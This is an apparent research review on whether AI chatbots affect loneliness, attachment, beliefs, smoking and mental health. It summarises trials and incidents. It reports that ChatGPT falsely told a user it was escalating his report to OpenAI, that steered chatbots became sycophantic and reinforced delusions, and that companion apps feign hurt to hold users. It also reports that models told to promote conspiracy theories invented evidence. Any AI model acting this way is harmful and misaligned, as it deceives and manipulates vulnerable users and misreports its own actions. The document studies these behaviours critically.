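The relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot lost most of their early lead in appeal, partly because people got used to them and partly because people warmed to the distant versions. Ratings of how engaging the chatbot was fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the distant ones, so the gap narrowed by 0.36 points per session. Over the 19 sessions after the first, it narrowed by about 7 of the original 11 points. A developer who tested these versions for one day would therefore greatly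 overestimate how much people would prefer the relationship-seeking ones a month later.

The trial's measure of emotional health combined questions about depression, anxiety and well-being, and its measure of social health combined loneliness and social connectedness. Both results are unusually precise, with confidence intervals that exclude even a small effect of 0.2 by a wide margin. Because the trial compared friendlier chatbots with colder ones, it shows that friendliness made almost no difference to health. It doesn't show whether chatbots in general affect health.

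The choice of topic mattered slightly more. After a month, people who had discussed emotional issues had marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than harmful. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-conversation trial or the month-long one. The paper reports the policy group's advantage over the one-conversation group as 0.09, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which is odd because the estimate is almost at the bottom of the interval.

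Steering increased the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. In tests across a wider range of doses, from −1.5 to 1.5, its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Some of the relationship-seeking versions' appeal may therefore have come from agreeing with people. An equally warm chatbot that was willing to disagree might have had different effects.

### Why does attachment outlast enjoyment?

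Kirk and colleagues borrow from addiction research the distinction between liking something and wanting more of it, which normally go together. In this trial, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as the weeks passed but felt sadder when the conversations ended. Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

This isn't necessarily unhealthy, because the excitement of a new friendship also fades while the attachment grows. But friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas people in this trial felt less understood by the chatbot over time.

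Because people may exaggerate their feelings in questionnaires, the researchers also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time. After a month, 44% did so, and their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had had one conversation. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately relationship-seeking version, but surprisingly many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some people probably did so out of politeness or curiosity.

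Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. They called wanting the chatbot more while liking it less a sign of dependency forming, though it is not a measure of clinical addiction. This group made up 23% of people, but 25% would land in it by chance if each trend were equally likely to go up or down and the two were unrelated. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who got a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those who got a distant one, or about one more person in every 23. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the increase was about one more person in every 11.

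Attachment peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5, and the strongest dose put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing models and found that the median model released in 2025 matched a dose of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already be fairly close to the level of friendliness at which people become most attached.

Long-term users of companion apps can become much more attached than the people in this trial. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They also expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of any other technology, though less than the loss of a pet. But ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to anyone in their lives. The surveys can't show that Replika's design caused the difference, because people who want a close relationship with a chatbot are more likely to choose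 Replika and keep using it.

De Freitas argues that companion chatbots also appeal to people's urge to look after others, for instance by acting hurt when a user tries to leave. If so, companies can imitate the reciprocity that Li thinks is missing, though the user's care doesn't help anyone.

### Does it matter whether people chose the chatbot?

Trials assign companions to people who may not want one, whereas most real users have chosen theirs. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that separated people's preferences from what they were assigned. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a person. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6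 in the second, and the human partner was a stranger. The researchers instructed both the AI and the stranger to be supportive.

People who chose the AI and got it rated their conversation higher on empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wanting to continue than people who talked to a stranger did. People who wanted a person but got the AI gave about the same ratings as those who talked to a stranger, except that they were somewhat more satisfied. The AI's messages to the two groups were equally empathetic, as graded by a second model, so the difference seems to come from how people received them.

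This may make trials underestimate how much companions help people who want them. It also makes praise from existing users weak evidence of how well a companion would suit someone whose doctor or care home chose it. But a good rating for a five-minute conversation isn't evidence of less loneliness, no matter who chose the conversation partner.

Afterwards, people said whom they would choose next time. Those who had just talked to the AI were much more likely to choose an AI than those who had talked to a stranger, whatever they had originally wanted. Shi and colleagues conclude that exposure to AI shifts people's preferences towards it. The paper's counts allow a comparison with the same people's first choices:

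| Assigned partner | People | Chose AI before talking | Chose AI for next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 68% | 70% |
| Human stranger | 415 | 62% | 46% |

Most of the final gap comes from people who talked to a stranger and became more willing to do it again. They found strangers less judgemental than they had expected. The AI group's overall preference barely changed, because almost as many people switched away from AI as switched to it. The researchers excluded more people from the human groups, often because of technical problems or very short conversations, so the groups may not be perfectly comparable.

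The paper's fourth study, the 981-person trial that Fang and colleagues reported, gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with an AI, a person or both. The share who would choose an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. These results and the lack of effect on loneliness come from the same people, so they shouldn't count as findings from two independent studies.

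The shift depended on what people talked about. Among those assigned personal topics, the share who would choose AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. It rose from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who chose their own topics, and hardly changed among those assigned non-personal ones. Because the researchers assigned these conditions at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift. The trial recorded what people said they would do, not what they did, so it doesn't show that anyone confided less in friends. The researchers also excluded many of the 2,539 enrollees for skipping conversations or surveys, so the results apply mainly to diligent users.

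### Do companions crowd out people?

Companion users could be lonelier than other people even if companions had no effect. Suppose 100 people are lonely and 100 are not, and 30 of the lonely people and 10 of the others use a companion. Then 30 of the 40 users are lonely (75%), compared with 70 of the 160 non-users (44%). A single survey would show the same pattern if companions were making people lonely. Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly and checking whether loneliness or companion use tends to change first.

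Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults over time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that they surveyed people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times in a year. The results depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to use chatbots more later, but chatbot use didn't predict a loss of connection.

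According to PsyPost, Folk and Dunn suspected that easy conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. Their broader measure gives that idea little support, and they call their analysis exploratory. Repeated surveys also can't rule out outside causes. For example, someone who goes through a divorce may start using a companion chatbot in March and feel loneliest in June. Using the chatbot would then seem to predict the loneliness, even if the divorce caused both.

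In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it heavily at the start tended to still use it heavily at follow-up. Their initial level of use had no direct association with their later well-being, but those who used it heavily at follow-up had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person.

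The researchers take this as support for displacement, the idea that time with the companion replaces time with people. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside that year's chatbot use. The results would look much the same if people had turned to Character.AI after losing touch with friends.

The link between chatbot use and well-being through in-person contact is also very weak. Users whose interaction was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return, and the heaviest users were among the least likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections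 can't fully make up for the missing data.

There is more evidence that lonely people seek out companion chatbots than that the chatbots make people lonely. Folk and Dunn's more stable measure supports this, and none of the trials that compared a chatbot with another activity found that it increased loneliness. However, participants in those trials were usually asked to use the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, which is unlikely to replace an evening with friends. It remains plausible that companions replace time with other people for those who use them for hours a day. The trials also can't rule out rare but serious harm, such as the deaths of young users that have led to lawsuits.

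A companion chatbot could ease a person's loneliness for a while and also leave them with less human contact. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few friends turn to a companion and then see even less of other people. Yutong Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", which eases loneliness without providing what people need in the long run. Researchers could test whether companions replace time with other people by asking randomly chosen heavy users to cut down and seeing whether they spent more time with others.

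### Who benefits?

The best evidence of benefit is for people who want to talk to an AI and need immediate relief. Shi and colleagues found that people who preferred the AI mostly saw it as less judgemental than a person. Someone too ashamed to tell a friend about a debt, for example, might well feel better after telling a chatbot.

People who feel close to a companion chatbot also say that it meets some of their social needs. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected in the relationship, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. A single survey can't show whether the bond or the feeling of being cared for came first.

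It is much less clear whether companions help the most isolated people. The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano recruited from the general population, so many participants may not have been very lonely to begin with. Li's students were at risk of loneliness but shared a campus with many people their own age. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of that trial, told UBC that companions might be more valuable for isolated elderly people. For a housebound widower, the alternative to a chatbot may be an evening alone rather than a text from a fellow student, and none of these trials tested that comparison.

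## Can a chatbot change beliefs and habits, and does the change last?

Beliefs and intentions are mental states too, and researchers were planning chatbots to change them well before ChatGPT. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 online conversations between two people as examples for a future chatbot to learn from. In each conversation, one person tried to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. The researchers gave the persuaders tips on strategy but told the other participants only that the conversation would be about a charity.

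The researchers labelled the persuaders' sentences in 300 conversations with ten strategies, such as giving evidence, telling a personal story or asking for a small sum first. Of the people the persuaders spoke to, 54% privately entered a donation. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have donated anyway.

Wang and colleagues could count the money, but some newer systems aim only to change the user's mental state. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a persuasion chatbot that guesses the user's intention from their messages, then the desire behind it, then the belief behind that, and uses these guesses to choose its next strategy. It scores the desire as −1 (against the chatbot's proposal), 0 (hesitant) or 1 (in favour). A turn succeeds if the desire moves towards the proposal, even if the user never acts on it.

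In experiments, chatbots now change beliefs and attitudes reliably. It is less certain that the change lasts or that people act on it.

### Can a chatbot talk people out of conspiracy theories?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand published the best-known trials, the ones behind DebunkBot, in 2024. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An LLM condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The chatbot then argued against the statement, and the participant rated it again. Belief fell more than it did among people who chatted about something unrelated, by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other. The reduction was still present at a follow-up two months later.

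These are very large effects for one short conversation, and several things besides good arguments could explain them. People might have deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or warmed to a polite listener. The statement participants rated also often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they now thought one detail was wrong.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations on 2,193 US adults by changing one feature at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

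| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| First | Chatbot informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Participants know the chatbot will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Rated statement omits the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
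| First | Participants rate the belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| First | Chatbot persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Unrelated conversation | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The other comparisons in the first experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so some of those features may still matter. For example, telling people about the chatbot's aim could plausibly reduce the effect by a few points, but it didn't eliminate it, which matters for whether such persuasion is legitimate.

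Most people became less sure of their theory without rejecting it. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated one.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which the average effect on conspiracy beliefs was 0.45 standard deviations. That is well below the 2024 results, but part of the gap may depend on which standard deviation is used to calculate the effect. Only people who rated their theory at 50 or more could take part, so their first ratings were close together. In the first 2026 experiment, the standard deviation of the ratings was 15.6 points before the standard conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing the 10.9-point fall by the first figure gives an effect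 of 0.70, while dividing it by the second gives 0.44.

The method depends on facts, but it also reduced belief in conspiracy theories when few facts were available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points more after the chatbot conversation than after an unrelated one, and by about 6 points more than after reading a list of the known facts. In the Trump experiment, when almost nothing was known about the shooter, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

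It is unclear whether talking to a debunking chatbot makes people warier of the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a second gunman. People who had talked to the chatbot had about half the odds of believing that the truth about him would stay hidden, compared with those who had not. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had made no difference to beliefs about a new attack on a church in Michigan, though it had lowered belief in conspiracy theories in general by about 3 points.

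### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger trials, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The average persuasive conversation moved people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no persuasive conversation.

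Personalisation, which many people fear most, added only 0.4 points. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. A newer version of GPT-4o beat an older one of about the same size by 3.5 points, so how a developer finishes training a model can matter more than its size.

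The researchers also trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one predicted to change the user's mind most. This increased the persuasive effect of open models by 2.3 points, enough to make a small one about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. It is the same kind of optimisation as training on thumbs-up ratings, but with belief change as the reward.

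Conversations with a chatbot were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. The difference was smaller for conspiracy beliefs, perhaps because the single message in the conspiracy experiment was tailored to each person's own reasons for believing.

Chatbots seem to be more persuasive than people because they are faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with elite debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The chatbots still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. But when the researchers limited a chatbot to about 55 words every 90 seconds, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

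### What happens to accuracy?

The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to the most persuasive version would therefore see about three times as many true claims as average (15.5 against 4.7) and about seven times as many false ones (6.6 against 0.9).

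The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. One model made more false claims when told to make up information, but it was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of accurate ones. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate and about equally persuasive, so the trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness isn't inevitable.

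Users have trouble noticing the errors. In the contest with debaters, people were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

### Does it work when nobody asked for a debate?

In most of these trials, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use by building a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

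The hidden campaign changed attitudes to a $1,500 monthly payment by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point of support. Another group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, which changed attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. In the hidden campaign, the assistant rarely found a chance to raise the topic, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw it mentioned.

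The comparison favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' trials, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 after a month, still about four times as large as the hidden campaign's. Persuasion therefore depends heavily on whether people are willing to have the conversation, and they are more likely to be willing when they want to change.

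### Do people act differently afterwards?

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions, which meant giving their name and email address on another website. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The versions that changed attitudes most were different from those that won the most signatures. For example, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for winning signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Because all eight strategies won similar numbers of signatures, the study could have missed a modest link between the two outcomes,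 but a change in attitude is still poor evidence that behaviour will follow.

In the contest with human experts, participants could also donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the charity that Wang and colleagues had used. The chatbot raised the average donation by 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p, compared with an unrelated conversation. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

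Quitting smoking is harder than giving away 21p because a smoker has to keep acting on the decision for months. Some studies measure only people's intention to quit. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), for example, tests an LLM that uses motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for changing, and measures how ready smokers feel to quit.

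Quit rates based on surveys depend on who replies. *Does the addition of a supportive chatbot promote user engagement* reports an experiment with 57,214 users of a quit-smoking app. If everyone who didn't answer the one-month survey is counted as a smoker, 15.8% of those offered a chatbot had quit, compared with 7.1% of the rest. Among those who answered, the figures were 79.5% and 73.3%. These numbers imply that about 20% of the chatbot group answered, compared with about 10% of the others, so much of the apparent doubling may come from the difference in response rates.

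Tests also don't always confirm people's reports that they have quit smoking. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults* describes a trial of a different app, which wasn't a chatbot, in which 129 participants reported at six months that they hadn't smoked for a week. Tests confirmed this for only 60 of them, though some of the others may not have provided a sample.

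The best single trial of a chatbot for quitting smoking used a breath test to check whether patients had stopped. Olano-Espinosa, Avila-Tomas and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population*, randomly assigned 513 patients in Madrid to a mostly scripted chatbot or to the usual help from a doctor or nurse. After six months, 26% of the chatbot group had stopped smoking, compared with 18.8% of the others. This is a useful gain over professional help, but its statistical significance was borderline. More than half the patients didn't complete the follow-up, and the researchers counted them as smokers. The breath test detects only recent smoking, so the claim of six smoke-free months relies partly on what patients reported.

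*AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites a meta-analysis of five trials in which people with a chatbot or similar program were 29% more likely to have quit at six months. If 10 in 100 people would have quit anyway, about 13 would quit with the program.

### How does this compare with depression and loneliness?

| Outcome | Measure | Latest check | What remained |
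|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Questionnaire about the past two weeks | Rarely long after the trial | A smaller benefit |
| Loneliness | Questionnaire | Two to four weeks | No lasting effect |
| Conspiracy belief | Rating of one statement | Two months | The reduction |
| Political attitudes | Rating of agreement with a policy | Five to ten months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Donations | Money given | About four and a half months | No detectable effect |
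| Smoking | Breath test and patient's report | Six months | 26% had quit, against 18.8% |

Chatbots have had their most impressive results with conspiracy beliefs, perhaps because people tend not to return to a factual claim once it has been refuted, whereas they keep hearing both sides of a political argument. No trial has tested this explanation.

Beliefs are easier to change than depression scores. Someone can lower their rating of a belief from 80 to 65 in a moment, but improving a depression score can require two weeks of better sleep. Participants in belief trials can also usually guess which answer the researchers hope for. But these trials are often far larger than trials of therapy chatbots, and their control groups also talk to a chatbot, which is a fairer comparison than a waitlist. Effects that last for months are hard to explain as politeness to the researchers.

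### Why can the same method instil a false belief?

A chatbot persuades people mainly by giving them many relevant claims, which they can't check during the conversation. The method therefore works for any conclusion the chatbot can make look well supported.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for it or against it. Three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

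| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The standard model's safeguards made almost no difference. Instructing the chatbot to be accurate cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds and left its correcting effect largely intact. The instruction worked partly because the chatbot sometimes began listing facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

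The instruction didn't remove the misleading effect, because true statements can also mislead. For example, a chatbot could truthfully say that the United States badly wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and leave the user to conclude that it faked the landing. Fact-checking each sentence wouldn't catch this.

A fourth experiment allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for it. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it despite the same instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but don't always. A chatbot may also strengthen a false belief without being told to persuade anyone, for example by agreeing with a user's delusions.

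Correction still had some advantages. Arguing against a theory was more likely than arguing for it to produce a very large change of mind, and it had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online. When the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had a chatbot rebut the false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting point. But this correction came immediately, from researchers who knew which claims were false, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never receive a correction.

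## What harm do they do, and how often?

Chatbots have encouraged delusions, given weight-loss advice to people at risk of eating disorders and failed to get help for suicidal users. In tests, newer models make such mistakes less often than older ones. Nobody knows how often chatbots harm real users, because trials are too small to detect rare harms and companies' figures have no comparison group.

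*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles and lists 22 kinds of harm. The list comes from only 32 of the articles, which discuss possible harms without measuring them. Thirteen mention privacy, 12 mention bias and 12 mention false information, but these counts reflect researchers' concerns and don't measure how often users are harmed. Diel and colleagues acknowledge that the rates and effects of these harms remain unclear. They also excluded articles about benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

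Most of the 22 harms come about in one of five ways:

| What goes wrong | Who is most at risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot agrees with a false or harmful belief | People with delusions or mania | Transcripts and simulated conversations |
| It gives advice that is wrong for this user | People with a condition the chatbot doesn't know about | Individual cases and tests of replies |
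| It misses a danger or doesn't act on it | Suicidal people | Tests of replies, and allegations in lawsuits |
| The user relies on it too much | Lonely or anxious people, and students | Surveys and a few experiments |
| The company exposes private data or closes the service | Anyone who has confided in it | Mostly argument, plus interviews after one closure |

In a few experiments, people who handed a mental task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks. This is the best-supported harm, though it has little to do with therapy. There is less evidence about what happens when a chatbot shuts down, but in interviews, 58 users of the companion app Soulmate compared losing it to a death. Dependence on chatbots is hard to separate from the loneliness that often comes before it.

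### How can agreement strengthen a delusion?

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the number patterns he keeps noticing might be a message. The chatbot calls this insightful and suggests what the message could mean. Its later replies build on this one, and a memory feature may carry the idea into next week's conversation. Encouraged, the man states the idea more firmly, and the chatbot agrees with the firmer version. If he then asks whether he is imagining things, he is relying on the chatbot to check a belief it helped create. One article in Diel and colleagues' review calls this "bidirectional belief amplification".

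The man can go wrong even if he reasons well at every step. Say he starts 10% sure that his idea is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so each agreement doubles his odds. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 9, and he is 78% sure. His mistake is the assumption. If the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement gives him no evidence, and he should still be 10% sure.

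Delusions involve more than faulty evidence. A chatbot is available all night, and lost sleep and social withdrawal both raise the risk of psychosis. Chatbots also tend to mirror the user, which therapists sometimes avoid doing. *The Digital Mirror* (Cavalera, Frisone and colleagues, 2026) describes how therapists use "calibrated mismatches", deliberately departing from the client's view so that the client can see it as one view among several.

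The best-documented case is that of Allan Brooks, whose conversations with ChatGPT in May 2025 ran to more than a million words. Adler (2025) analysed them with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in the transcript, so software could have detected the pattern. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI, which Adler calls a false promise.

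One transcript shows that the process can happen, but not how often it does or whether Brooks would have become deluded anyway. Research on what is often called "AI psychosis" can't answer those questions yet. Diel and colleagues found only seven articles on it, six of them conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots on simulated users, and the chatbots reinforced delusions more when users hinted at them than when users stated them openly.

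Heavy chatbot use may also be a result of the illness. People in the early stages of psychosis often search the internet for explanations of what they are experiencing, and some now ask a chatbot. Someone who is becoming manic may write thousands of messages because they can't sleep. In both cases heavy chatbot use would be an early symptom, even if the chatbot then made the illness worse.

### How did an eating disorder chatbot end up giving diet advice?

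Advice that is sound for most people can be dangerous for the person who receives it. The best-known example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered on its website. Researchers had designed Tessa as a rule-based chatbot to help prevent eating disorders. In a randomised trial, women at risk who used it became less concerned about their weight and shape than women on a waitlist.

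In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had advised her to count calories, eat less and weigh herself every week. The association took Tessa offline within days. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, said that an upgrade had added generative AI to its system, so the chatbot that gave this advice differed somewhat from the one that had done well in the trial.

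A doctor might give the same tips to an overweight patient, but for someone with an eating disorder, counting calories and frequent weighing can be part of the illness. The chatbot should have answered differently because of where it was being used. Suppose that 5 of every 100 people who ask a general-purpose assistant how to lose weight have an eating disorder, compared with 80 of every 100 who ask on an eating disorder charity's website. The same reply would then be dangerous for 5 of every 100 people using the assistant and 80 of every 100 using the charity's website.

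Tessa's maker could have prevented the error by keeping the script or by testing the new version on people like Maxwell. Such errors are harder to prevent in general-purpose assistants, because they often have no information about who is asking. Diel and colleagues cite a later analysis of conversations between patients and chatbots that also found a risk of harmful replies about eating disorders.

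Other conditions carry other risks. One of the 16 mental health experts whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed runs a support group for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. For people with the disorder, asking for reassurance is often a compulsion, and each reassuring answer prompts another question. The expert thought a chatbot would help more by telling them that it is all right not to know.

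### What goes wrong when a user is suicidal?

A chatbot first has to recognise the danger, which is difficult when a user only hints at it. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs could safely stand in for therapists. In an example that Ajmani and colleagues quote, the user mentions having just lost a job, then asks about tall bridges in New York. Each half of the message is ordinary on its own, and GPT-4o replied with a list of bridges, whereas a therapist would have asked about the job loss.

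Moore and colleagues also tested models for stigma. They gave each model short descriptions of people with different conditions and asked questions such as how willing the model would be to work closely with the person. The answers showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Such stigma could do harm even without dangerous advice, since someone who senses disapproval may stop talking about their symptoms.

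In the studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed, chatbots sometimes overestimated how serious a case was compared with mental health professionals, and sometimes underestimated it. Treating every sad message as an emergency can also do harm, by interrupting a useful conversation or teaching people to hide what they feel.

Even a chatbot that recognises the danger and responds kindly may leave the user without help from another person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died by suicide. A therapist who had known could have made a safety plan with her or involved her family. Therabot's developers had staff who could phone a user at risk, but a general-purpose assistant can usually only urge the user to contact someone.

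OpenAI has tried to alert parents when teenagers are at risk, with poor results so far. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these alerts did not work. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, in which the guardrails on ChatGPT's version for teenagers did not work as promised.

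### Are newer models safer?

Newer models do much better than older ones in the largest independent test so far, published in August 2026 by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released from May 2024 to July 2026. Other models then graded the conversations for 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped define.

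GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The newest models also almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it, and they directed users to human support more often than the older models did. The differences among the newest models matter as much as the improvement, because the worst reinforced delusions or mania about 18 times as often as the best.

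Many of the remaining failures occurred when a user asked for help with a task. Newer models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user, and a few helped write farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) quotes Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, as saying that models "aren't great at detecting" such distress. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it listed bridges. A model trained to be useful responds to the task in a message, even though the task may be the least important part in a crisis.

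Transluce tested most models through the interface that software developers use, which was the only way left to test the older ones. ChatGPT and similar apps may have had extra safeguards at the time. But when Transluce used special access from three companies to compare the apps with the developer interface for current models, it found that the apps were generally no safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

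OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 92% of difficult test conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, compared with 27% for the version released in August. For suicide and self-harm, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians who compared the update with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and mania and 52% fewer about suicide. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a bad reply is partly a matter of opinion.

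The jump from 27% to 92% probably exaggerates the progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new mental health test around cases that its existing models had not handled well. If two equally safe models each failed on 10 out of 100 conversations, but on different ones, a test made up of the first model's 10 failures would give it 0% and the second model 100%. OpenAI cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary conversations, and neither does the size of the improvement.

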